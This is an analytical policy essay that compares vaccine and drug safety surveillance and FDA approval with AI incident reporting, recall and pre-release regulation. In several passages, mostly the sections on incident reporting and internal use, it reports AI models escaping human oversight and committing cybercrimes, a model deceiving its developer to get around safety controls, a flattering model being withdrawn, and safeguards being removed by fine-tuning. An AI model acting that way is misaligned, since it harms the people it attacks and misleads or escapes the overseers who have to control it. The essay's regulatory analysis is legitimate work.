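| Clots per 100,000 people a year | Expected cases | Six reported cases as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 3.8 |

Even at the highest rate, chance would produce six or more cases only about six times in a thousand.

That figure overstates the evidence, because CDC chose the age group after seeing who had fallen ill. For all 6.86 million doses, the same calculation gives between 1.9 and 7.7 expected clots, a range that includes the six observed. One of the six women was also 18, too young for the group CDC used in the comparison. Healio (2021) reported that Shimabukuro called the analysis "relatively crude".

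The low platelets were better evidence. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a study of Finland's national registers, found that the two conditions normally occur together in 0.18 people per million every 28 days. Among all American recipients, that would mean:

6.86 × 0.18 × 20.5/28 ≈ 0.9 cases

Six is far above that, even without selecting an age group. Doctors in Europe had reported the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar carrier virus.

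Background rates depend on how each database records a diagnosis. The Finnish researchers found 167 episodes of the clot in the registers but could confirm only 117 from scans and laboratory results. The *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* team had earlier found that rates varied between databases, and recommended taking the background rate from the same database as the cases.

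The Vaccine Safety Datalink was of little help because it had records of only about 113,000 doses of the vaccine, with no cases among them. At the risk CDC later measured, about 0.4 cases would be expected from that many doses, so finding none was likely even though the danger was real.

### Looking at the data every week

Safety researchers do not want to wait a year before their first analysis, but testing repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A conventional test has a 5 per cent chance of signalling a difference when none exists. If researchers apply it ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent.

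Sequential testing corrects for this by setting a higher bar. In a common version, researchers calculate a score at each look from the number of cases so far, *c*, and the number expected, *μ*. When *c* is larger than *μ*:

score = *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

For a single test, a score above about 1.4 would be significant. If researchers plan to keep testing until they would expect ten cases by chance, they need a score of about 3.5. Statisticians choose this higher threshold so that a harmless product has only a 5 per cent chance of ever crossing it during that period.

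With six clots and 0.79 expected, the score is 7.0, well above the threshold for a signal. At CDC's highest background rate, it is 3.6, just above the threshold. Also leaving out the 18-year-old lowers it to 2.3, which is below the threshold. The sequential method corrects for repeated looks at the data, but not for an uncertain background rate.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses sequential methods in its Rapid Cycle Analysis. Researchers choose in advance which illnesses to monitor, so they depend on spontaneous reports to notice any others.

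### The ten-day pause

On 13 April, CDC and FDA (2021) announced that they were reviewing the six cases and recommended pausing use of the vaccine. Four of the six women had already received heparin, the usual drug for clots. The agencies warned doctors against using heparin to treat these patients because the illness resembled a rare reaction to heparin itself.

During the pause, investigators worked out which cases to count. By 16 April, an international group had drafted a definition of the syndrome that also covered clots elsewhere in the body. *Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) following Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (Shimabukuro, 2021) describes how FDA doctors read new reports every day and requested medical records for every possible case. By 21 April, they had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses. The rate was highest among women in their thirties, at 11.8 cases per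 million doses.

CDC's vaccine advisers then weighed the harm against the benefit. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, give these estimates for each million doses, compared with no vaccination:

| Group | COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
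| Women aged 18 to 49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 or over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |

On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about clots. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

Those four had a good case. Three of the 15 patients had died, so seven cases might mean one or two deaths, against six prevented. The comparison was also with giving no vaccine, although two other vaccines without this risk were available. But supplies were limited in April, and the single dose suited homeless people and others who might not return for a second. In December 2021, when supplies were ample, the advisers compared the vaccines with each other and voted 15 to 0 to prefer the alternatives. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports that CDC had by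 then counted 54 cases and eight deaths among people who received the 14.1 million doses given up to the end of August.

The early pattern was partly misleading, because women under 50 made up 13 of the first 15 cases but only 26 of all 54. It is also not clear that the warnings to doctors saved lives. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

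The pause also damaged confidence in the vaccine, and the share of people willing to take it fell from 49 to 19 per cent within days. Survey results differed on whether the pause put people off COVID-19 vaccines in general. FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022, mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one, and ended its authorisation in 2023 at the company's request.

### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

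The clots appeared within about two weeks of vaccination. A harm that takes months to diagnose is much harder to measure, as European authorities found with Pandemrix, GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine against the 2009 flu pandemic. About 30 million Europeans received it. In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported narcolepsy in vaccinated children and teenagers. Narcolepsy is a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day.

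Finland could link its national records of vaccinations and hospital diagnoses through each person's identity number. Nohynek and colleagues used these records in a 2012 study of everyone born between 1991 and 2005. They found 9.0 cases of narcolepsy per 100,000 person-years among people vaccinated with Pandemrix, a 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, and 0.7 among the rest, a ratio of 12.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). They estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case for every 16,000 children and teenagers vaccinated.

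Studies in other countries found smaller effects. An English study put the risk in children at about one in 55,000 doses, and a large Swedish study found about three times the normal rate in people under 20. In Quebec, which used a very similar GlaxoSmithKline vaccine, the estimate was about one case per million doses.

Part of the disagreement is about diagnosis. People with narcolepsy often wait years for a diagnosis, and news of a possible link probably led parents of vaccinated children to see a doctor sooner, which would inflate the early difference between the groups. Some analyses limited to the months before the publicity still found a raised risk, so earlier diagnosis cannot be the whole explanation. The influenza virus may also have contributed. Narcolepsy in China rose about threefold after the pandemic, although few of the patients had been vaccinated. The Finnish and English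 evidence shows that Pandemrix caused some cases, but it does not settle how many.

The vaccination campaign was over by the time anyone noticed the link between Pandemrix and narcolepsy. In July 2011, European regulators advised against giving the vaccine to people under 20 unless no other suitable vaccine was available. This protected future patients but came too late to help people who were already ill.

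### Taking a product off the market

When only one batch is faulty, the company needs to know where it went. Manufacturers print a lot number on each package and record which distributors received each lot. These records often stop at the hospital, where staff may not write down the number, as happened with the three deaths that FDA most strongly linked to heparin. A fault in every batch, like the clotting risk, requires a decision about the whole product.

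Such a withdrawal need not be permanent. In February 2005 the makers of Tysabri, an antibody for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales three months after approval because some patients had developed an often fatal brain infection. Many other patients had benefited and wanted it back. FDA let it return in 2006 under a programme that registers every prescriber, infusion centre and patient, and requires regular checks for signs of infection. A restricted return like this works only if the company controls who gets the product.

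### StarLink maize

A crop is harder to control because it can reproduce and mix with other crops. StarLink was a maize variety engineered to make Cry9C, a protein that kills insects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides that plants produce, approved StarLink in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use only. Cry9C resisted heat and digestion, as some food allergens do, and the EPA lacked the evidence to rule out allergies.

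The restriction depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink apart from other maize. But the two look the same and pass through the same silos, and pollen blows from field to field. StarLink covered less than 1 per cent of the country's maize fields in 2000, but in September campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found it in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and recalls eventually covered about 300 products. Aventis, which owned StarLink, gave up the maize's registration in October and helped pay to divert the harvest into feed and industrial use.

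FDA received 51 reports of illness from people who thought they had reacted to it. CDC concluded that 28 of them had symptoms that fitted an allergic reaction, and investigators tested blood from people in this group for antibodies to Cry9C and found none. EPA's scientific advisers considered this weak reassurance. The test used Cry9C from bacteria, which might differ from the protein in maize, and nobody had blood from a person with a known Cry9C allergy to confirm that the test worked. The researchers who tested the soybean with the Brazil-nut gene did have blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts.

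Removing StarLink maize from the food supply took years. EPA recommended testing maize for Cry9C, the StarLink protein, until 2008, when hardly any samples still contained it. The agency also stopped approving crops for animal feed only.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

AI companies now have reporting duties too. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and sometimes to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

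| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report describes the harm and the events that led to it, and a root-cause analysis can come later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

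California's SB 53 generally requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The National Law Review also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, even if no one is injured.

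### What incident reporting produced in 2026

The public has learned little from these reports so far. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the state does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027. Under the EU code, reports also go to officials, and nobody is required to publish them.

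In its first test, in 2026, SB 53's definition did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered the omission a mistake, according to the same article. The definition's injury requirement probably explains the gap. The EU code has no such requirement for a serious cybersecurity breach, so a similar event could fall under its five-day deadline.

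In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the incidents by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office announced the next steps in November, including mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

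*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices matter elsewhere. New York and Illinois have also passed incident-reporting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. If each state defines an incident differently, nobody will be able to add up the reports, even once officials publish them.

### Complete logs, but no background rates

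AI developers can monitor their products in use much better than vaccine makers can. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record every conversation, so it knows the exact total it needs to calculate how often a problem occurs. It can also search millions of conversations for a particular kind of bad answer within hours, without waiting for anyone to complain. VAERS relies on people to submit reports and doesn't count everyone who was vaccinated.

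The difficulty begins when the harm happens to a person. Suppose 50 million adults use a chatbot every week, in a country where 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If users have the same risk as everyone else, the number who die within seven days of using it, by coincidence alone, is:

50,000,000 × 14/100,000 × 7/365 ≈ 134 a week

A dozen reports of people who died after talking to the chatbot would therefore not show either that it had increased the risk or that it was safe. A 10 per cent increase in risk would mean 13 extra deaths a week, which is about as much as the number normally varies from week to week. An individual conversation can still be strong evidence of harm, for instance if the model encouraged someone to die, but it does not show how common the harm is.

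A better calculation would need the background rate among people similar to the users, who may be lonelier or younger than average. It would also need a risk period, meaning a set time after exposure in which to count cases. Vaccination happens on one day, but many people use a chatbot every day, so that period has no clear start. Investigators would also have to agree on what counts as a case. Medical experts drafted a definition of the clotting syndrome within days because doctors everywhere measure platelets in the same way. No comparable measurement exists for emotional dependence on a chatbot or for a cyberattack to which a model contributed.

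Some harms never appear in the developer's logs. In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) give the example of software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. If it invents a detail and nobody corrects it, other doctors may copy the error into later notes until no one can tell where it came from. Ong and colleagues also expect under-reporting because reporting relies on busy clinicians, and they point out that nobody tracks unapproved uses of these tools.

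Linking conversations with medical records would answer some of these questions, but both are highly private. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run does. As in Sentinel, a regulator could send developers a search program to run on their own logs and receive only totals. This would work for counting bad answers, though the regulator would need to check that the developer had searched all its logs. Counting injuries would still require consent or a trusted organisation to link the two sets of records.

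### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts much faster than a company can recall a vaccine, because it has no distributors to trace and no packages to retrieve from customers. OpenAI, for example, replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for all users in about a day. Customers may have built products around the old version, but most can switch to another.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and some bills in the US Congress would create emergency powers. These powers would do little about an open-weight model. The developer can delete the weights from its website and ask hosting services to do the same, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep running and sharing them, and the developer usually has no list of those people.

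StarLink maize is the nearest precedent, though in some ways it was easier to withdraw. Farmers usually buy new seed every year, so the contaminated supply gradually ran out. Model weights do not wear out, and anyone with a copy can make any number of others. Most users will eventually move to better models, which reduces accidental harm, but a person who wants the old model for a dangerous purpose has no reason to switch.

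Restrictions on use are no more dependable. A licence that forbids certain uses of an open-weight model relies on users to comply, much as StarLink's approval relied on grain merchants. Ansari finds that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 methods of monitoring and controlling models in use, but that they are adequate only when the company running the model cooperates. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into the model. The decision to release an open-weight model is therefore close to final, and most of the evidence has to be gathered before it.

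### Why surveillance comes too late for a first catastrophe

Surveillance always lets some harm happen first. A rough estimate of how much is:

harm before withdrawal = harm per case × (cases needed to raise the alarm + cases per day × days to respond)

Suppose a hosted model starts giving 1,000 people a day bad advice about a minor illness. If 20 complaints are enough to reveal the problem and replacing the model takes two days, about 2,000 people will have received bad advice, and most of them can still correct the mistake. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable here, especially if the alternative is to delay a useful product for months.

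If a model helped someone start an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, one case would be enough to raise the alarm, but that case would already be a catastrophe. A faster response might limit the spread, but withdrawing the model would not stop the epidemic. Lasting injuries such as narcolepsy pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because even a perfect recall leaves the first patients ill.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a model is safe. A model with a one in 20 chance of causing such a disaster in a year would still have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the year without one. The regulator would then see the same record as it would for a harmless model, and it would have no background rate to compare with because nothing of the kind had happened before.

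Surveillance can still help if it counts the failures that precede a disaster. These might include safeguards that were late to stop an attempt to get weapons advice, or a model that broke into another company's system without hurting anyone. Such events are more common than catastrophes, and developers can investigate them while there is still time to change the model. The EU code treats near misses as a reason to update a model's safety report. SB 53 mostly doesn't cover them until someone is hurt, except in its category for deception.

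## Giving a regulator the power to approve AI models

If reports of harm come too late to prevent the worst harms, someone has to be able to demand evidence before release. The FDA can do this because companies cannot sell a new medicine without its permission. AI developers have adopted some similar practices, but as of December 2026 they still mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready to release.

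### What makes drug law binding

Drug law also puts the burden of proof on the company. Inspectors can enter its factory and check its records, and FDA's chemists, doctors and statisticians can reanalyze its data. In the Myozyme case, for example, an FDA statistician noticed that Genzyme had changed its main measure during the trial.

These powers reinforce one another. Carpenter and Ezell explain that FDA can set detailed rules for testing because companies need its decision and FDA needs their test results to decide. A company with many drugs in development also has good reason to behave well, because much of its future profit depends on products that FDA has not yet approved.

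FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 commitments and submitted another eight for review. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, similarly argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market.

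Congress took more than half a century to give FDA its full veto over drugs. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling if FDA did not object within 60 days.

That deadline nearly let thalidomide, a sedative, onto the American market. A company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the deadline each time. By the time the company gave up in 1962, the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Congress then reversed the default, so that a new drug stays off the market until FDA approves it.

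### The American framework that nobody has published

Congress has given no agency a comparable power over AI models. The main federal policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

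An executive order on AI sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

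The government soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress.

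CBS News reported that the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June.

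The label is fair, since OpenAI agreed to wait just after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licensing law tolerable to the companies it covers, such as a published standard and a clear right of appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a model. It accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants disclosure and court review.

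The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money. FDA opens its own reasoning to more scrutiny by publishing reviews of the drugs it approves, which is how outsiders know that its staff disagreed about crofelemer.

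The White House has also negotiated voluntary promises from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They signed an accord in September and agreed deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep every promise on time and still release several models before an auditor reported on any of them.

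### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would replace these promises with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
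|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if the model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary |
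| When | Before release | By emergency order, in the July version | Before internal or external use, and by emergency order |

MONITOR is the closest to drug law because a developer would need approval for every advanced model it released. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could report that a model was risky even if the developer had not failed any legal test. FRONTIER does have penalties, and the July version allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That version also had the Commerce Department license the verifiers.

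Under SAFE AI, the government sets the standards and government staff do the testing. FDA, by contrast, leaves most testing to companies and examines their data. Independent verifiers could therefore work for AI, if the regulator can see all their results and repeat the tests it doubts. A verifier that a developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to fail its client, which is one argument for placing government staff at the developer. But those staff could also grow too close to the company, so the regulator would need to rotate them.

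A veto also has little force if the regulator can lose it by missing a deadline. OpenAI has proposed mandatory pre-release testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by the deadline. The strength of the rule would then depend on CAISI's staffing. The 1938 drug law had a similar weakness, and a reviewer less stubborn than Kelsey might have let the 60-day deadline pass.

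SAFE AI's timing is poor. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028.

The bills' supporters want to leave room for stricter state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). FRONTIER's July version would have overridden some state rules, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would override stronger state laws, impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block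 unsafe models.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Overriding state law would therefore remove fairly light duties today, but it would also stop states from imposing heavier ones later if Congress's rules proved weak.

### Binding duties without approval in the EU

EU law goes further than US law, but it does not require approval before release. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that they will pass it.

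Officials may still see a developer's safety report too late to influence a release. Under the code of practice, the developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In some circumstances, it can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

The code is not law, but in August 2025 the Commission and member states judged it an adequate way to comply with the AI Act, so a developer can demonstrate compliance by following it. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties but must show the Commission another way of meeting them. A signatory that breaks the code faces legal consequences only if it has also failed to meet the Act's requirements.

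The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The Act treats AI systems differently from the models inside them. Some high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, need a conformity assessment before they are sold, though the developer often does it itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* criticises the Act for defining a "serious incident" only for systems. Model developers must report serious incidents too, but they could dispute what the term means. The code gives more detail, but only for companies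 that accept it.

### Why approval fits AI badly

A law alone would not put an AI regulator in FDA's position. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because FDA can identify the product and its maker, knows how to test for the main risks and can usually see that the tests were done. Companies also find it hard to develop and sell a new drug in secret. Advanced AI meets these conditions less well.

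An AI model is hard to define as a product because so many people can change it. Thousands of patients who take the same drug provide evidence about one product. But if thousands of people use a model through different companies, with different tools and fine-tuning, a regulator may not know which results it can combine.

This contrast is greater for pills than for biologics. Antibodies vary too, but their makers report changes and often know which differences matter to patients. An AI regulator would often have neither reports of changes nor a developer who knows which differences matter.

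Uncertainty about harm is a more serious problem. Economists call it "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because nobody has imagined some of the possible harms. They compare attempts to break a model's safeguards with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers of AI models similarly tend to look for the disasters they can already imagine.

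AI can also do harm before it goes on sale. Thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas an abandoned drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, or even for running the data centre where it takes place. Because the damage can spread across borders, strict rules in one country offer limited protection if another has none.

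Enforcing such rules would take a lot of people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks file detailed accounts every quarter. AI developers have no similar tradition of disclosure, and a company can get a worrying test result without anyone outside knowing. A drug trial is harder to hide because it involves hospitals, patients and registration with the FDA.

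Carpenter and Ezell still consider a modified form of approval plausible, because governments can create some of the missing conditions. Drug trials are visible partly because the law requires companies to register them. Governments could similarly require firms that supply computing power to report large training runs. Through lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, regulators would also learn what to test for before they had to decide whether a model could be released.

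Carpenter and Ezell are less worried than many people that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once looser than America's, but it became stricter over time. That is a single precedent from an industry whose products take years to develop, so it provides little reassurance about the next two or three years of AI. They admit the main weakness of learning by experience, which is that the first catastrophe might come before regulators have learned enough.

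### What other researchers take from FDA

In its 2023 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute was more willing to borrow from the FDA right away. It recommended that developers have to prove their models are safe, and that regulators examine the evidence directly throughout a model's life. It also recommended access for outside researchers and industry fees to fund the regulator.

Charging developers fees is a practical way to fund a regulator. A drug company pays FDA more than $4 million for a full review of a new drug, which a leading AI developer could easily afford. But fees also make the agency partly dependent on the industry it regulates. American drug companies negotiate review deadlines with FDA every five years, when Congress renews the fees. An AI law would do better to set the fees without letting developers bargain over how reviewers work.

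AI Now instead emphasised that FDA makes companies find out whether their drugs work. Companies had little reason to do this before the law required trials, and doctors know much of what they do about medicines because a regulator demanded the evidence. AI Now argues that AI regulators should also ask for evidence of benefit as well as safety. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, which has no single benefit to test. But a regulator could at least require evidence for specific claims, such as a claim that a model gives sound medical advice.

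### The cost of delay

Opponents of approval have a simple objection: a model may be out of date before a regulator has finished with it. Comparing drug reviews with recent model releases shows the problem:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| FDA's target for a standard review of a new drug | 10 months, after a 60-day filing period |
| FDA's target for a priority review | 6 months, after the same filing period |
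| Government access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
| From GPT-5.6's limited launch to clearance for a broad one | 12 days |
| From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 97 days |
| From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 29 days |

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. If it had submitted the model for a standard drug review that day, a decision would have been due in August 2026, after the company had launched GPT-5.6.

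Delay can also cause deaths, as the withdrawal of RotaShield probably did in poor countries. A better model might help doctors catch mistakes or help companies find security flaws before criminals do. If only American developers have to wait, some customers will move to foreign or open-weight models that nobody has reviewed.

But the comparison overstates the harm from delay. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months and each review takes one month. Every model comes out a month late, but so does its successor, so each is still the newest for three months. Users are always one month behind, but they don't lose a third of each model's benefit.

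That works only if reviewers keep up with submissions. If they reviewed one model at a time and took six months over each, they would finish only four of eight models submitted over two years, and the backlog would keep growing. Too few staff could therefore do more damage than strict standards.

Most of the cost of drug approval also comes from the trials, not from FDA's decision, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. AI developers already run many safety tests before release, and a regulator could start reviewing the results during training. FDA similarly lets makers of some urgently needed drugs submit parts of an application as they finish them. Minor updates could skip most of the process if they passed a comparison like the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test.

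Whether the remaining delay is worthwhile depends on what it might prevent. Suppose a new model would bring users $20 million of extra benefit a day, so a 30-day review costs $600 million. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the review would catch half of the models that would otherwise cause one, the review pays for itself when the chance of disaster is above:

$600 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 1.2 per cent

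If the worst plausible harm were $1 billion, the review would cost more than it saved even if that harm were certain. This supports long reviews for a few models with dangerous capabilities and none for the rest. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, nobody knows the real probabilities. They also warn against imposing the strictest rules just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

Time spent on a review can also be useful. If a model is good at finding security flaws, early access lets software companies and hospitals fix some of the flaws before attackers get the same tool. The June order includes trusted partners partly for this purpose.

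### Models in use before approval

Requiring approval before sale would not cover everything a company does with a model before selling it. Drug law had the same gap in the thalidomide case. While Kelsey was holding up the application, the company did not need FDA's permission to give tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research, and those doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients.

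A company must now send FDA its animal results, manufacturing information and a trial plan before it first gives an experimental drug to people. It can begin the trial after 30 days unless FDA objects. An ethics board also reviews the plan, and participants must give informed consent. The company usually starts with a few dozen people and expands the trials as evidence accumulates.

AI companies use new models internally before release, often to write code and help with research. Such a model may have access to the company's systems and, through them, the internet. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and accused companies of not being fully open about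 incidents involving unreleased models.

A permission system modelled on drug trials might look like this:

| Experimental drug | Unreleased AI model |
|---|---|
| Animal results and a trial plan before the first human dose | Results from a sealed test environment and a plan for use, before access to real systems |
| Dozens of volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands | One small team, then a department, then the whole company |
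| An FDA order to halt the trial | An order to suspend internal use |
| Reports of unexpected deaths within seven days | Prompt reports of escapes, sabotage or unauthorised access |
| Participants' informed consent | No close counterpart |

The last row is a reason to be stricter with AI. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking a risk, but a company hacked by an escaped model never agreed to take one.

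A 30-day wait could be more disruptive before a company uses a model internally than before it launches one, because researchers use each new model to help build the next. Notifying the regulator would probably be enough for early experiments in a sealed environment. The company should need the regulator's permission before wider use of a model that can hack or do research by itself, and a missed deadline by the regulator should not count as permission.

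Existing rules cover little of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require them to wait for a response. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the market. Its preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. However, some duties for the most advanced models begin during development.

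Among the American bills, SAFE AI goes furthest, because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release. The July version of FRONTIER would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders covering development, internal use and release. Those orders would help after a warning sign, but only once the department had heard about it.

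SAFE AI would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. FDA has no comparable power over how quickly a drug company invents new medicines. To enforce a limit on capability gains, CAISI would need a measure of capability that developers could not easily game, and enough access to see what their unreleased models were doing.
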